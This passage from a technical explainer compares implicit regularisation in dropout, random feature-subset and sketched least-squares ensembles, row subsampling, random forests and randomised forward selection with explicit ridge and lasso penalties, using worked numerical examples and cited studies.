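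Noise may also affect which solution a finite network reaches. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, found in experiments that dropout led to flatter minima than standard gradient descent. It also made the input weights of the hidden units line up along a few directions, so the network behaved like a smaller one. Their theory mainly covers dropout on the last hidden layer, but they saw the same effects with dropout applied more generally.

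## Is averaging least-squares fits on random feature subsets the same as ridge?

Feature subsampling fits a separate model to each random subset of features and averages the models, whereas dropout trains a single set of coefficients. If every model is an ordinary least-squares fit, a large ensemble matches ridge exactly when the features are orthonormal, and approximately when there are many independent features of equal variance. When the features are correlated, the ensemble generally differs from ridge unless we randomly mix the features before subsampling them.

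### Orthonormal features

Suppose each model uses m of the d features, chosen at random, and gives the others a coefficient of zero. If the features are orthonormal, a feature's least-squares coefficient b does not depend on which other features are in the model, so the feature has coefficient b in every model that includes it and zero in the rest. On average, a feature appears in a fraction m/d of the models, so with many models its averaged coefficient is b × m/d.

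Ridge multiplies every coefficient by 1/(1 + λ), which equals m/d when λ = (d − m)/m. Mentch and Zhou (2019) prove this result in *Randomization as Regularization* to help explain why random forests work. The values for the three-coefficient example follow.

| Features per model m | Matching λ | Averaged coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3, 1, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2, 0.67, 0.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 0.33, 0.07 |

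Dropout with a keep probability of m/d gives the same coefficients. They stay in the ratio 15 to 5 to 1, so the ensemble doesn't behave like the lasso, even though each model sets some coefficients to zero.

Features can have different chances of selection. If feature j enters a model with probability pⱼ, averaging multiplies its coefficient by pⱼ, which is equivalent to a ridge penalty of (1 − pⱼ)/pⱼ on that coefficient. *Random Subset Averaging* (2025) gives the best probability as the squared true coefficient divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the coefficient's least-squares estimate. With true coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.2 and a variance of 1, the best probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.04. The expected total squared error is then 1.44, compared with 2.31 for the best ridge fit. But the true coefficients are unknown, and estimating them from the same outcomes would make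 the selection depend on the noise.

### Matching by degrees of freedom

When the features are not orthonormal, we can use degrees of freedom to find which ridge fit an ensemble could match. A least-squares fit on m features has m degrees of freedom, if the features are linearly independent and we choose them without looking at the outcomes. Degrees of freedom are proportional to the sum of the covariances between each outcome and its fitted value. Averaging the models' fitted values averages these covariances, so the ensemble also has exactly m degrees of freedom, however many models it contains.

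If the ensemble equals a ridge fit, that fit must also have m degrees of freedom. With orthonormal features, ridge has d/(1 + λ) degrees of freedom. Setting this equal to m gives λ = (d − m)/m again.

### Two correlated features

The two standardised features have correlation 0.9 and least-squares coefficients 3 and 1. If each model uses one feature, regressing on the first gives a coefficient of 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, because the first feature picks up most of the second one's effect. Regressing on the second gives 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Each feature has coefficient zero in the model that omits it, so averaging the two models gives 1.95 and 1.85.

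Ridge has one degree of freedom here when λ = 0.436, but its coefficients are 1.81 and 1.44.

| Method | Shrinkage of common part | Shrinkage of contrast | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 3, 1 |
| Average of one-feature fits | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.95, 1.85 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.436 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.81, 1.44 |

No other λ works either, because ridge would need λ = 0.1 to match the ensemble on the common part and λ = 1.9 to match it on the contrast. Like ridge, the ensemble still shrinks the low-variance direction more. Its coefficients are the same as those from a single gradient descent step of size 1/2 from zero. More generally, averaging all d one-feature regressions on standardised features gives the same coefficients as one gradient step of size 1/d from zero.

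Unequal feature variances also make the ensemble differ from ridge. As with dropout, the ensemble's predictions don't depend on the features' units, so they can match ridge's in general only if we standardise the features before fitting ridge.

### Many independent features

LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, compare the ensemble's prediction error with ridge's. They assume independent Gaussian features with variance 1 and a linear model with noise variance σ². The squared true coefficients sum to 1, so predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. The number of features d and the number of samples n grow together, with d/n approaching a constant γ. Each model uses m < n features, a fraction α = m/d of the total.

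With infinitely many models, the excess risk is

((1 − α)² + σ²α²γ) / (1 − α²γ).

The formula follows from comparing pairs of models. The squared error of an average is the product of two models' errors, averaged over all pairs of models. Two random subsets share a fraction α² of the features and both omit a fraction (1 − α)². The average product equals the excess risk of one least-squares fit on the shared features only, with the features that both models omit acting as extra noise.

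A small α leaves out too much signal, and a large α lets in too much noise. The best α is the smaller solution of

γα² − (1 + γ + γσ²)α + 1 = 0,

and the excess risk is then exactly 1 − α. Suppose there are 1,000 samples, 500 features and noise variance 1. Least squares on all features has an excess risk of 1, no better than predicting zero. The best ensemble uses 293 features per model, or α = 0.586, and has an excess risk of 0.414.

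LeJeune and colleagues prove that this minimum equals the excess risk of ridge with the best λ, if the true coefficients are independent Gaussian draws with equal variances. Under this isotropic prior no linear method can do better than ridge, so the ensemble is optimal as well. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) also concludes from the literature on ensembles of linear models that these ensembles don't predict better than optimally tuned ridge.

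For large n and d, matching the degrees of freedom in this setting gives

λ = (d − m)/m × (1 − m/n).

With m = 293 this is 0.5, which is also the best ridge penalty here. The formula for orthonormal features would give 0.71. They differ because random features are slightly correlated in any finite sample, which spreads the eigenvalues and lowers ridge's degrees of freedom for a given λ. If n is much larger than m, the last factor is close to 1 and the two formulas nearly agree.

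### How dropout differs from averaging separate fits

LeJeune and colleagues also explain how the ensemble relates to dropout. An ensemble of k models has k × m coefficients, because each model fits its own. If the models instead share one set of d coefficients, these are chosen to minimise the models' average squared error. Doing this with infinitely many subsets, using one random subset per step of stochastic gradient descent, is the same as dropout without the division by q.

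Sharing coefficients makes no difference with orthonormal features, but it does with correlated ones. If each model in the ensemble keeps each of the two correlated features with probability 0.5, as dropout does, a quarter of the models have both features, half have one and a quarter have none. The ensemble's average coefficients are 1.73 and 1.18, while dropout's are 1.40 and 1.22. A model with only the first feature can raise its coefficient to 3.9, but dropout has to use the same coefficient whether or not the second feature is present. Dropout therefore has 0.75 degrees of freedom, while the ensemble has exactly one on average.

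Dropout can reproduce ordinary ridge on features with unequal variances if we keep each feature with probability v/(v + λ), where v is its variance, and multiply its fitted coefficient by that probability after training. LeJeune and colleagues suspect that the best ensemble would also need to select features with unequal probabilities when the features are correlated or have unequal variances, but they leave that case open.

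### Mixing the features first

*Asymptotically free sketched ridge ensembles* (Patil and LeJeune, 2023) extends the equivalence to correlated features by replacing subsets with sketches. A sketch turns the d features into m new ones, each a random weighted sum of the originals. Each model fits least squares or ridge on its own sketch.

The key condition is asymptotic freeness, which roughly requires the directions that the sketch keeps to be unrelated to the eigenvectors of X'X/n as the problem grows. A sketch that treats all directions alike satisfies this condition, but choosing raw features may not. If the features are uncorrelated but have different variances, the eigenvectors are the feature axes, so raw subsets are aligned with them. A large ensemble then multiplies every coefficient by m/d, whereas ridge shrinks the coefficients of low-variance features more.

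If each model uses one random combination of the two correlated features, with every direction equally likely, the average of many such fits has shrinkage factors of 0.81 and 0.19, so its coefficients are 1.81 and 1.44. Ridge with λ = 0.436 gives exactly these values, which one-feature fits could not reproduce.

For large problems, Patil and LeJeune prove that the prediction error of K averaged models is approximately

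the error of an equivalent ridge fit + a non-negative term / K.

If the individual models have no penalty, we can match any positive ridge penalty by setting m to that ridge fit's degrees of freedom. The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes depend on the features. It also covers test data from a different distribution than the training data, because the decomposition holds there too.

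Practical sketches take less computation than a full random rotation. CountSketch, for example, gives each feature a random sign and adds it to one of m totals. In Patil and LeJeune's simulations, CountSketch and a randomised cosine transform behaved as the theory predicts.

These equivalences apply to models that minimise squared error, with or without a ridge penalty, and they require the features to be chosen at random without using the outcomes. Greedy methods, including the trees in random forests, use the outcomes to choose features, and *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) finds that the analogy with ridge and lasso is incomplete for these methods.

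### What a small ensemble loses

With few models, some features appear too often and others too rarely. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, note that with orthonormal features the ensemble multiplies each coefficient by the fraction of models that include it. If we draw ten models with two of the three features each, that fraction averages 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the largest averaged coefficient has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.45. In the version where each least-squares estimate has noise variance 1, this extra variation raises the expected total squared error from 2.45 to 2.74. Fitting each of the three possible pairs once would avoid the problem, but with 20 out of 30 features there are about 30 million possible subsets.

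LeJeune and colleagues' formula for a finite ensemble gives the loss in large problems. The table shows the excess risk for two cases, using the subset size that is best for an infinite ensemble.

| Models | d = n/2, noise variance 1 | d = 2n, noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.415 | 0.54 |
| Infinitely many (best ridge) | 0.414 | 0.51 |

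In the case with little noise, the best subset size is 0.98n, or 49% of the features. Each model then has barely enough samples to determine its coefficients, so its error is very large, and even the average of ten models is worse than predicting zero. If we can only fit ten models, smaller subsets are better. Using 31% of the features instead of 49% reduces the excess risk of the average from 3.16 to 0.72.

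Averaging these fits reduces both bias and variance, if we count the error from omitted features as bias. This differs from the usual claim that averaging reduces only variance. In the first case of the table, going from one model to infinitely many reduces the bias from 0.59 to 0.21 and the variance from 0.41 to 0.21. Each model omits different features, so averaging cancels part of the error from these omissions.

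Rescaling the predictions can make up for a poor choice of m. In the first case, an infinite ensemble that uses half the best number of features has an excess risk of 0.57. Multiplying its predictions by 1.91 lowers this to 0.44, close to the best value of 0.414. LeJeune and colleagues derive the best multiplier, which is above 1 when the subsets are too small and below 1 when they are too large.

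The 1/K term also lets us estimate the risk of the equivalent ridge fit from sketched models. If one sketched model has risk R₁ and the average of two has risk R₂, the ridge risk is about 2R₂ − R₁. In the first case, R₁ = 1.00 and R₂ = 0.707, which gives 0.414. Patil and LeJeune use this estimate to tune ridge on large data sets without fitting it to all the features.

Ma and Sun study how much the fitted coefficients change when one sample or one feature is removed. For a single least-squares fit on random rows and features, the expected squared change does not shrink as the number of samples n grows, and it peaks when the numbers of sampled rows and features are about equal. Part of this change comes from the random subset, which they redraw after each removal. In a large ensemble, the expected squared change falls as 1/n. Away from the peak, adding more than about n models makes little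 further difference.

### Subsampling rows instead of features

Bagging, which random forests also use, gives each model a random sample of the training rows. In the setting of LeJeune and colleagues, this has no effect on a large ensemble as long as every model has more samples than features, though the ensemble needs more models to converge. With d = n/2 and noise variance 1, giving each model 32% of the samples instead of all raises the excess risk of an ensemble of 100 models from 0.42 to 0.56, but the limit as models are added is still 0.414.

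Row subsampling does regularise when each model is fitted to k samples and k is smaller than the number of features. Each model can then fit its samples exactly, and we take the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This fit has k degrees of freedom, so the average of the models does too.

This kind of ensemble matches ridge even with correlated features. Suppose the outcome is exactly 3x₁ + x₂ for the two Gaussian features with correlation 0.9, and each model sees a single sample. For a sample with feature values (2, 1), the outcome is 7 and the smallest exact fit has coefficients (2.8, 1.4). Averaging these fits over very many samples gives coefficients of 1.81 and 1.44, which is again the ridge solution with λ = 0.436. Random samples point in random directions, so they mix the features without a separate sketch.

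In *Subsample Ridge Ensembles*, Du, Patil and Kuchibhotla (2023) prove that tuning k with no penalty, tuning λ on all the samples, and tuning both lead to the same lowest risk. The result holds for linear models with general feature covariances, in the limit of large n and d.

The settings with equal risk form a straight line if we plot the penalty λ against d/k. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, derive the line's endpoints for any covariance. For independent features of equal variance, the matching ridge penalty on the full data is (d − k)/k × (1 − k/n), the formula for feature subsampling with k in place of m. With 1,000 samples and 100 features, for example, these ensembles are all equivalent:

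| Samples per model | Penalty λ in each model |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 95 | 0.475 |
| 208 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

Patil and Du drop the assumption of a linear model and show that the coefficients match, not just the risks. Any fixed weighted sum of the coefficients, such as the prediction for one new sample, is asymptotically the same along the line, even with one model. The total squared error matches only as the number of models grows, because it adds up small random errors in many coefficients, which must be averaged out. The gap in risk is inversely proportional to the number of models.

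They also show how to estimate the matching penalty from the data alone. They tested it on three sets of images, whose pixels do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. With 100 models per ensemble, the risks and weighted sums of coefficients varied little along each estimated line.

The equivalence also implies that the risk of ridge with the best λ never rises as n grows relative to d, if the signal and noise levels stay fixed. Patil and Du prove this for the best ensemble, which has the same risk. Unpenalised least squares, by contrast, can predict worse when we add samples, because its error peaks when n is close to d.

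Generalised cross-validation correctly estimates the error of feature-sketched ensembles of any size, so it can be used to tune them, although it can fail for early-stopped gradient descent. Patil and LeJeune tested it on a collection of news articles with five models, each of which compressed 30,617 features to 515, and the estimate closely followed the test error. With row subsampling, the estimate is correct for infinitely many models, but Du and colleagues prove that it can fail for two, because the training error then mixes samples that a model has fitted exactly with samples it was not trained on. In their experiments, roughly ten models were enough for the estimate to be useful.

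## Does the comparison hold for random forests and other greedy methods?

Unlike the averaged least-squares fits, a random forest uses the outcomes to pick the best of its randomly drawn features. With noisy data, drawing fewer features still acts somewhat like raising a ridge or lasso penalty. But the shrinkage depends on how the features rank against each other, and drawing fewer features can lower the training error, which a larger penalty can't do.

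### How a random forest picks its splits

A random forest grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is a random draw of n training samples with replacement. The algorithm starts with all the samples in one cell. It draws m of the d features at random, tries every threshold on each of them, and makes the split that most reduces the sum of squared differences between the outcomes and their cell averages. It repeats this in each new cell, with a fresh draw of m features, until the cells are small. A tree's prediction is the average outcome in the cell containing the input, and the forest averages the predictions of its trees.

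Software usually calls the number of candidate features mtry, and a common default in regression is a third of the features. If m = d, every split considers all the features and the method is called bagging. Zhou and Mentch (2021) note in *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* that most packages also grow the trees to almost full depth.

### Evidence that fewer features act like a larger penalty

Mentch and Zhou estimated the degrees of freedom of forests on three linear problems and one nonlinear one, with m/d set to 0.1, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. For any limit on the number of leaves, the degrees of freedom rose with m. This held at signal-to-noise ratios (the variance of the true function divided by the variance of the noise) of both 3.52 and 0.09.

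Fewer degrees of freedom should help most when the data are noisy. A simulation study tested this by comparing bagging with forests that considered a random third of the features at each split. It covered signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6 and repeated each simulation 500 times. The forests' advantage shrank as the ratio rose, and bagging eventually did better. On a nonlinear function with five features, the forests stayed ahead up to higher ratios when the training sample was larger.

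They also tried every possible m and recorded which gave the lowest average test error over 500 repetitions. The best m rose with the signal-to-noise ratio on both a linear and a nonlinear problem, with 50 samples and with 500. Similarly, the best λ for ridge falls as the noise decreases.

The noise level of real data is unknown, so Mentch and Zhou added noise to the outcomes of 15 real data sets, with up to half the variance of the original outcomes. The forests' advantage over bagging generally grew with the noise, though in two data sets it first fell slightly, by at most 0.2% of the outcome variance. They subtracted the initial gap between the two methods in each data set, so these results don't show which method was ahead before they added noise. Mentch and Zhou conclude that forests do well in practice because many real data sets are noisy.

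### Randomised forward selection against the lasso

If random candidate sets act as a penalty, they should also help methods without trees. Forward selection builds a linear model by repeatedly adding the feature that most reduces the training error and refitting by least squares. Mentch and Zhou randomised it as a random forest randomises trees, using a bootstrap sample for each model and a random set of candidate features at each step, then averaged the models.

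They compared it with the lasso and the relaxed lasso, which averages the lasso coefficients with a least-squares fit on the features the lasso keeps.

| Samples | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Randomised selection with tuned m was best up to medium signal-to-noise ratios |
| 100 or 500 | 10 or 100 | With m/d fixed at 1/3, it beat the lasso at every ratio |
| 50 or 100 | 1,000 | Most methods were similar at low ratios; the relaxed lasso was much better at high ones |

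With orthonormal features, averaging again multiplies each least-squares coefficient by the share of models that include the feature. But a greedy method selects useful candidate features more often than others, so their coefficients shrink less, which is closer to the lasso than to ridge.

### Weights that depend on rank

*Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* works out these shares exactly for orthonormal features when every model uses all the training samples. Forward selection then picks the candidate with the largest least-squares coefficient in absolute value. A feature's share therefore depends on its rank, the number of steps k, and m and d, but not otherwise on the size of its coefficient.

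The smallest interesting case has three features, one step and two candidates, which gives three equally likely pairs. The greedy step picks the feature with the largest coefficient from the two pairs that include it, the middle one from the remaining pair, and never the smallest. The weights are therefore 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

| Candidates m | Weights | Averaged coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
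| 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2, 0.33, 0 |
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0.33, 0.07 |

With m = 1 there is no choice to make, so the result is the ridge solution with λ = 2. With m = 2 the result matches neither ridge nor lasso. Ridge would need λ = 0.5 to match the first coefficient and λ = 2 to match the second. The lasso would have to subtract the same amount from both coefficients, but here they shrink by 1 and 0.67.

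An elastic net with τ = 0.6 and λ = 0.2 also gives 2, 0.33 and 0, but this match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. If the smallest least-squares coefficient were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the elastic net would give it 0.25, while the ensemble would still give it 0. If the two largest were almost equal, at 3 and 2.9, the ensemble would turn them into 2 and 0.97. A small change in the outcomes that reversed their order would also reverse which one gets the larger weight, so the ensemble's coefficients would jump, whereas ridge and lasso coefficients change continuously with the outcomes.

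With many features, the weight of the feature with rank j is approximately

1/(1 + exp(α(j − c))),

where α = −log(1 − m/d) and the midpoint c is 1/2 + log(exp(αk) − 1)/α. This is a logistic curve that falls from high ranks to low ones. The table shows it for k = 10 steps.

| Rank | All features | m/d = 1/3 | m/d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
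| 11 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Reducing m flattens the curve, making it more like ridge's constant factor, and never increases the overall size of the fitted values. But the weights add up to k, because each model keeps exactly k features, so a smaller m shifts weight from the top-ranked features to lower-ranked ones. In the running example, the middle coefficient grows from 0 to 0.33 as m falls from 3 to 2.

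### Training error and degrees of freedom

With orthonormal features, a larger λ in ridge or the lasso never lowers the training error and never raises the degrees of freedom. Neither rule holds for m in randomised forward selection.

In the running example, the training error rises as m falls. Its excess over the least-squares fit, averaged over the samples, is 1.04 for m = 3, 1.48 for m = 2 and 4.46 for m = 1. But if the largest coefficient were 2 instead of 3, the values would be 1.04, 0.93 and 2.24, so m = 2 would fit the training data better than m = 3. Going from m = 3 to m = 2 moves a third of the weight from the largest coefficient to the middle one. This adds a ninth of the square of the largest coefficient to the training error and removes five ninths of the square of the middle one, so the error falls whenever the largest is less than 2.24 times the middle one.

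The degrees of freedom can fall at the same time. Suppose the outcomes are pure Gaussian noise, so all three true coefficients are zero, and each least-squares coefficient has variance 1.

| Candidates m | Excess training error | Degrees of freedom | Expected squared error of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.64 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Going from three candidates to two improves the fit and lowers the degrees of freedom. Going from two to one lowers the degrees of freedom but worsens the fit, which is the usual trade-off.

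*Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* proves a general version, comparing the averaged model with ordinary forward selection that takes the same number of steps. Some m below d lowers the expected training error if there are enough features and the k coefficients just below the cut-off are not too small compared with the top k. The degrees of freedom do not rise if each extra step of ordinary forward selection adds no more of them than the step before, which holds when the signal is weak. The averaged model usually keeps more than k features, so the result is not an advantage at a fixed number of features.

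With a strong signal, a smaller m can raise the degrees of freedom. Suppose one true coefficient is so large that forward selection always picks that feature when it is a candidate, and the other two coefficients are zero. With m = 3, a single step uses one degree of freedom, because every model selects the same feature. With m = 2, a third of the models don't have the strong feature among their candidates. They pick the larger of two noise coefficients, which uses 1.64 degrees of freedom, so the average over all models is 1.21. With m = 1 the average is 1 again, so the degrees of freedom first rise and then fall as m shrinks.

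The same pattern appeared in simulations with 1,000 samples and 100 correlated features, ten of which had an effect. Cross-validation chose m. At signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05 and 0.25, randomising reduced both the degrees of freedom and the prediction error at every number of steps from 1 to 20. At a ratio of 1, it increased the degrees of freedom near ten steps, and it raised the prediction error at exactly ten steps but lowered it at all others. So Mentch and Zhou's finding that randomness helps most in noisy data also holds here, but randomising does not act simply as a penalty that trades fit for stability.

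### The older view that only variance falls

The variance of an average of many trees is approximately the variance of one tree times the correlation between two trees. If that correlation is 0.5, averaging can't remove more than half of the variance, however many trees there are. Drawing random features makes the trees less alike, which lowers the variance that remains after averaging. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) reports that randomising an algorithm often increases its bias, but usually by less than its variance.

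Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests in 2001, suspected that they reduce bias as well as variance but could not see how. An influential 2009 textbook by Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Friedman attributed the improvement to variance reduction alone. Several later papers disagree, although they don't all define bias the same way.

### Patterns that a greedy search misses

Greedy methods can make a bad first choice, which choosing from a random subset of features sometimes prevents. In the earlier three-feature example, the outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂, and x₃ has correlation 0.6 with each of them. Forward selection picks x₃ first, as the diagonal network did, and after two steps its average squared training error is 0.44. With two random candidates at each step, a third of the models don't have x₃ as a first candidate, so they select x₁ and x₂ and fit exactly. If ties always go to x₁, the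 averaged model has an error of 0.19.

Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, found the same effect in forests. In their simplest example, two features are uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, minus 1 if x₂ is between 0.6 and 0.65. To isolate this band, a tree must split on x₂ twice, but the first of these splits lowers the average squared error by only about 0.004, while splitting x₁ in the middle lowers it by 0.0625. An ordinary tree therefore splits on x₁ for about three levels before it splits on x₂. With 500 training samples, each cell then holds about 60 samples, of which only about three are in the band.

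If each split considers one randomly chosen feature, half of the splits use x₂ from the start. With 500 trees and a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, the test error was 0.029 for the forest and 0.046 for bagging. The forest also had a lower training error, 0.005 compared with 0.007 for bagging.

Liu and Mazumder then added two such bands to each of two smooth functions and estimated bias and variance from 500 simulations. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, lowering m/d from 1 to about a third reduced the squared bias and the variance. Without the bands, it reduced the variance but increased the bias. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.042, noise hid the bands, and lowering m increased the bias even when they were present. When irrelevant features were added, bias was lowest at a larger m, because small candidate sets then often contained no useful features.

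On functions with bands, the forests' advantage over bagging grew as the noise fell in these simulations, which is the opposite of Mentch and Zhou's result. Both results can be right, because Mentch and Zhou simulated smooth functions. How often real data contain such narrow bands is an open question.

Liu and Mazumder also tested whether degrees of freedom explain the forests' success. They limited the number of leaves in bagged trees to match a forest's degrees of freedom. The limited trees did no better than ordinary bagging at any noise level, while the forest did better when the noise was high. Zhou and Mentch, however, found that shallower trees help forests when the signal is very weak. The two papers set the tree depth differently, since Liu and Mazumder chose it to match the degrees of freedom rather than to minimise the error.

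### Functions that a single tree can't represent

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, argue that averaging also widens the range of functions a model can learn. Suppose one training sample has feature values (0, 0) and outcome 0, and another has (1, 1) and outcome 1. A tree can separate them by splitting on either feature. For a new sample at (1, 0), a tree that splits on the first feature predicts 1 and a tree that splits on the second predicts 0. Their average is 0.5, which neither tree could predict on its own.

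Both trees and their average fit the two training outcomes exactly, so all three have two degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom depend only on the training predictions, so they don't capture the extra smoothing at new inputs. Curth and colleagues therefore recommend a measure of smoothing that also applies to test inputs.

Mei, Fan and Lv (2024), in *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests*, derive formulas for forests whose splits don't depend on the training data. Their trees choose splits using the true function instead. With binary features and a linear model, a single tree has squared bias from every useful feature it hasn't split on. In a large forest, the squared bias from a feature is its maximum multiplied by the probability that two independently grown trees both miss it. If each tree splits on a feature with probability 0.5, that feature adds half of its maximum squared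 bias to a single tree, on average, and a quarter to a forest.

The forest's variance also falls, because it depends on the splits that two trees share. With 1,000 samples, a tree with seven levels of splits has a variance of about 0.128 times the noise variance. If two trees typically shared three splits, the forest's variance would be about 0.008 times the noise variance. Irrelevant features can therefore help the forest, since different trees are unlikely to split on the same ones.

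This compares a forest with one of its own trees, and Mei and colleagues count the bias of each random tree separately. Under the usual definition, which first averages over the random draws, adding trees cannot change the bias. Their simulations gave mixed results on a separate question, whether a smaller m reduces bias. With 100 features, of which five had equal effects, a smaller m increased the bias and lowered the variance. When the five effects differed in size, a moderately smaller m could reduce both bias and variance. The calculations also leave out the errors that noisy data cause in the splits of real trees.

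*Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* also cites a 2025 paper by Revelas, Boldea and Werker as evidence that subsampling reduces bias. It notes that this evidence is still mostly experimental for greedy methods that use the outcomes. Its own theorems do not cover full random forests.

### Column subsampling in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting libraries such as XGBoost also offer column subsampling, which draws a random subset of features for each tree, level or split. Each boosted tree depends on the earlier ones, so the results of the forest experiments above don't carry over directly.

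A small calculation with the three orthonormal features suggests what it does. Each boosting step chooses the candidate most correlated with the residuals and moves its coefficient a small fraction of the way to its least-squares value. The table shows the average coefficients when the largest reaches 2.5, for very small steps.

| Candidates per step | Coefficients | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|
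| 3 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | Lasso, τ = 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5, 0.59, 0 | Neither |
| 1 | 2.5, 0.83, 0.17 | Ridge, λ = 0.2 |

Without subsampling, boosting follows the lasso here, as forward stagewise regression does. With one candidate feature per step, every feature gets the same number of steps on average, so all three coefficients shrink by the same factor, as in gradient descent. Column subsampling therefore moves boosting from the lasso towards ridge in this example. Trees complicate this, because each split changes which further splits are available.
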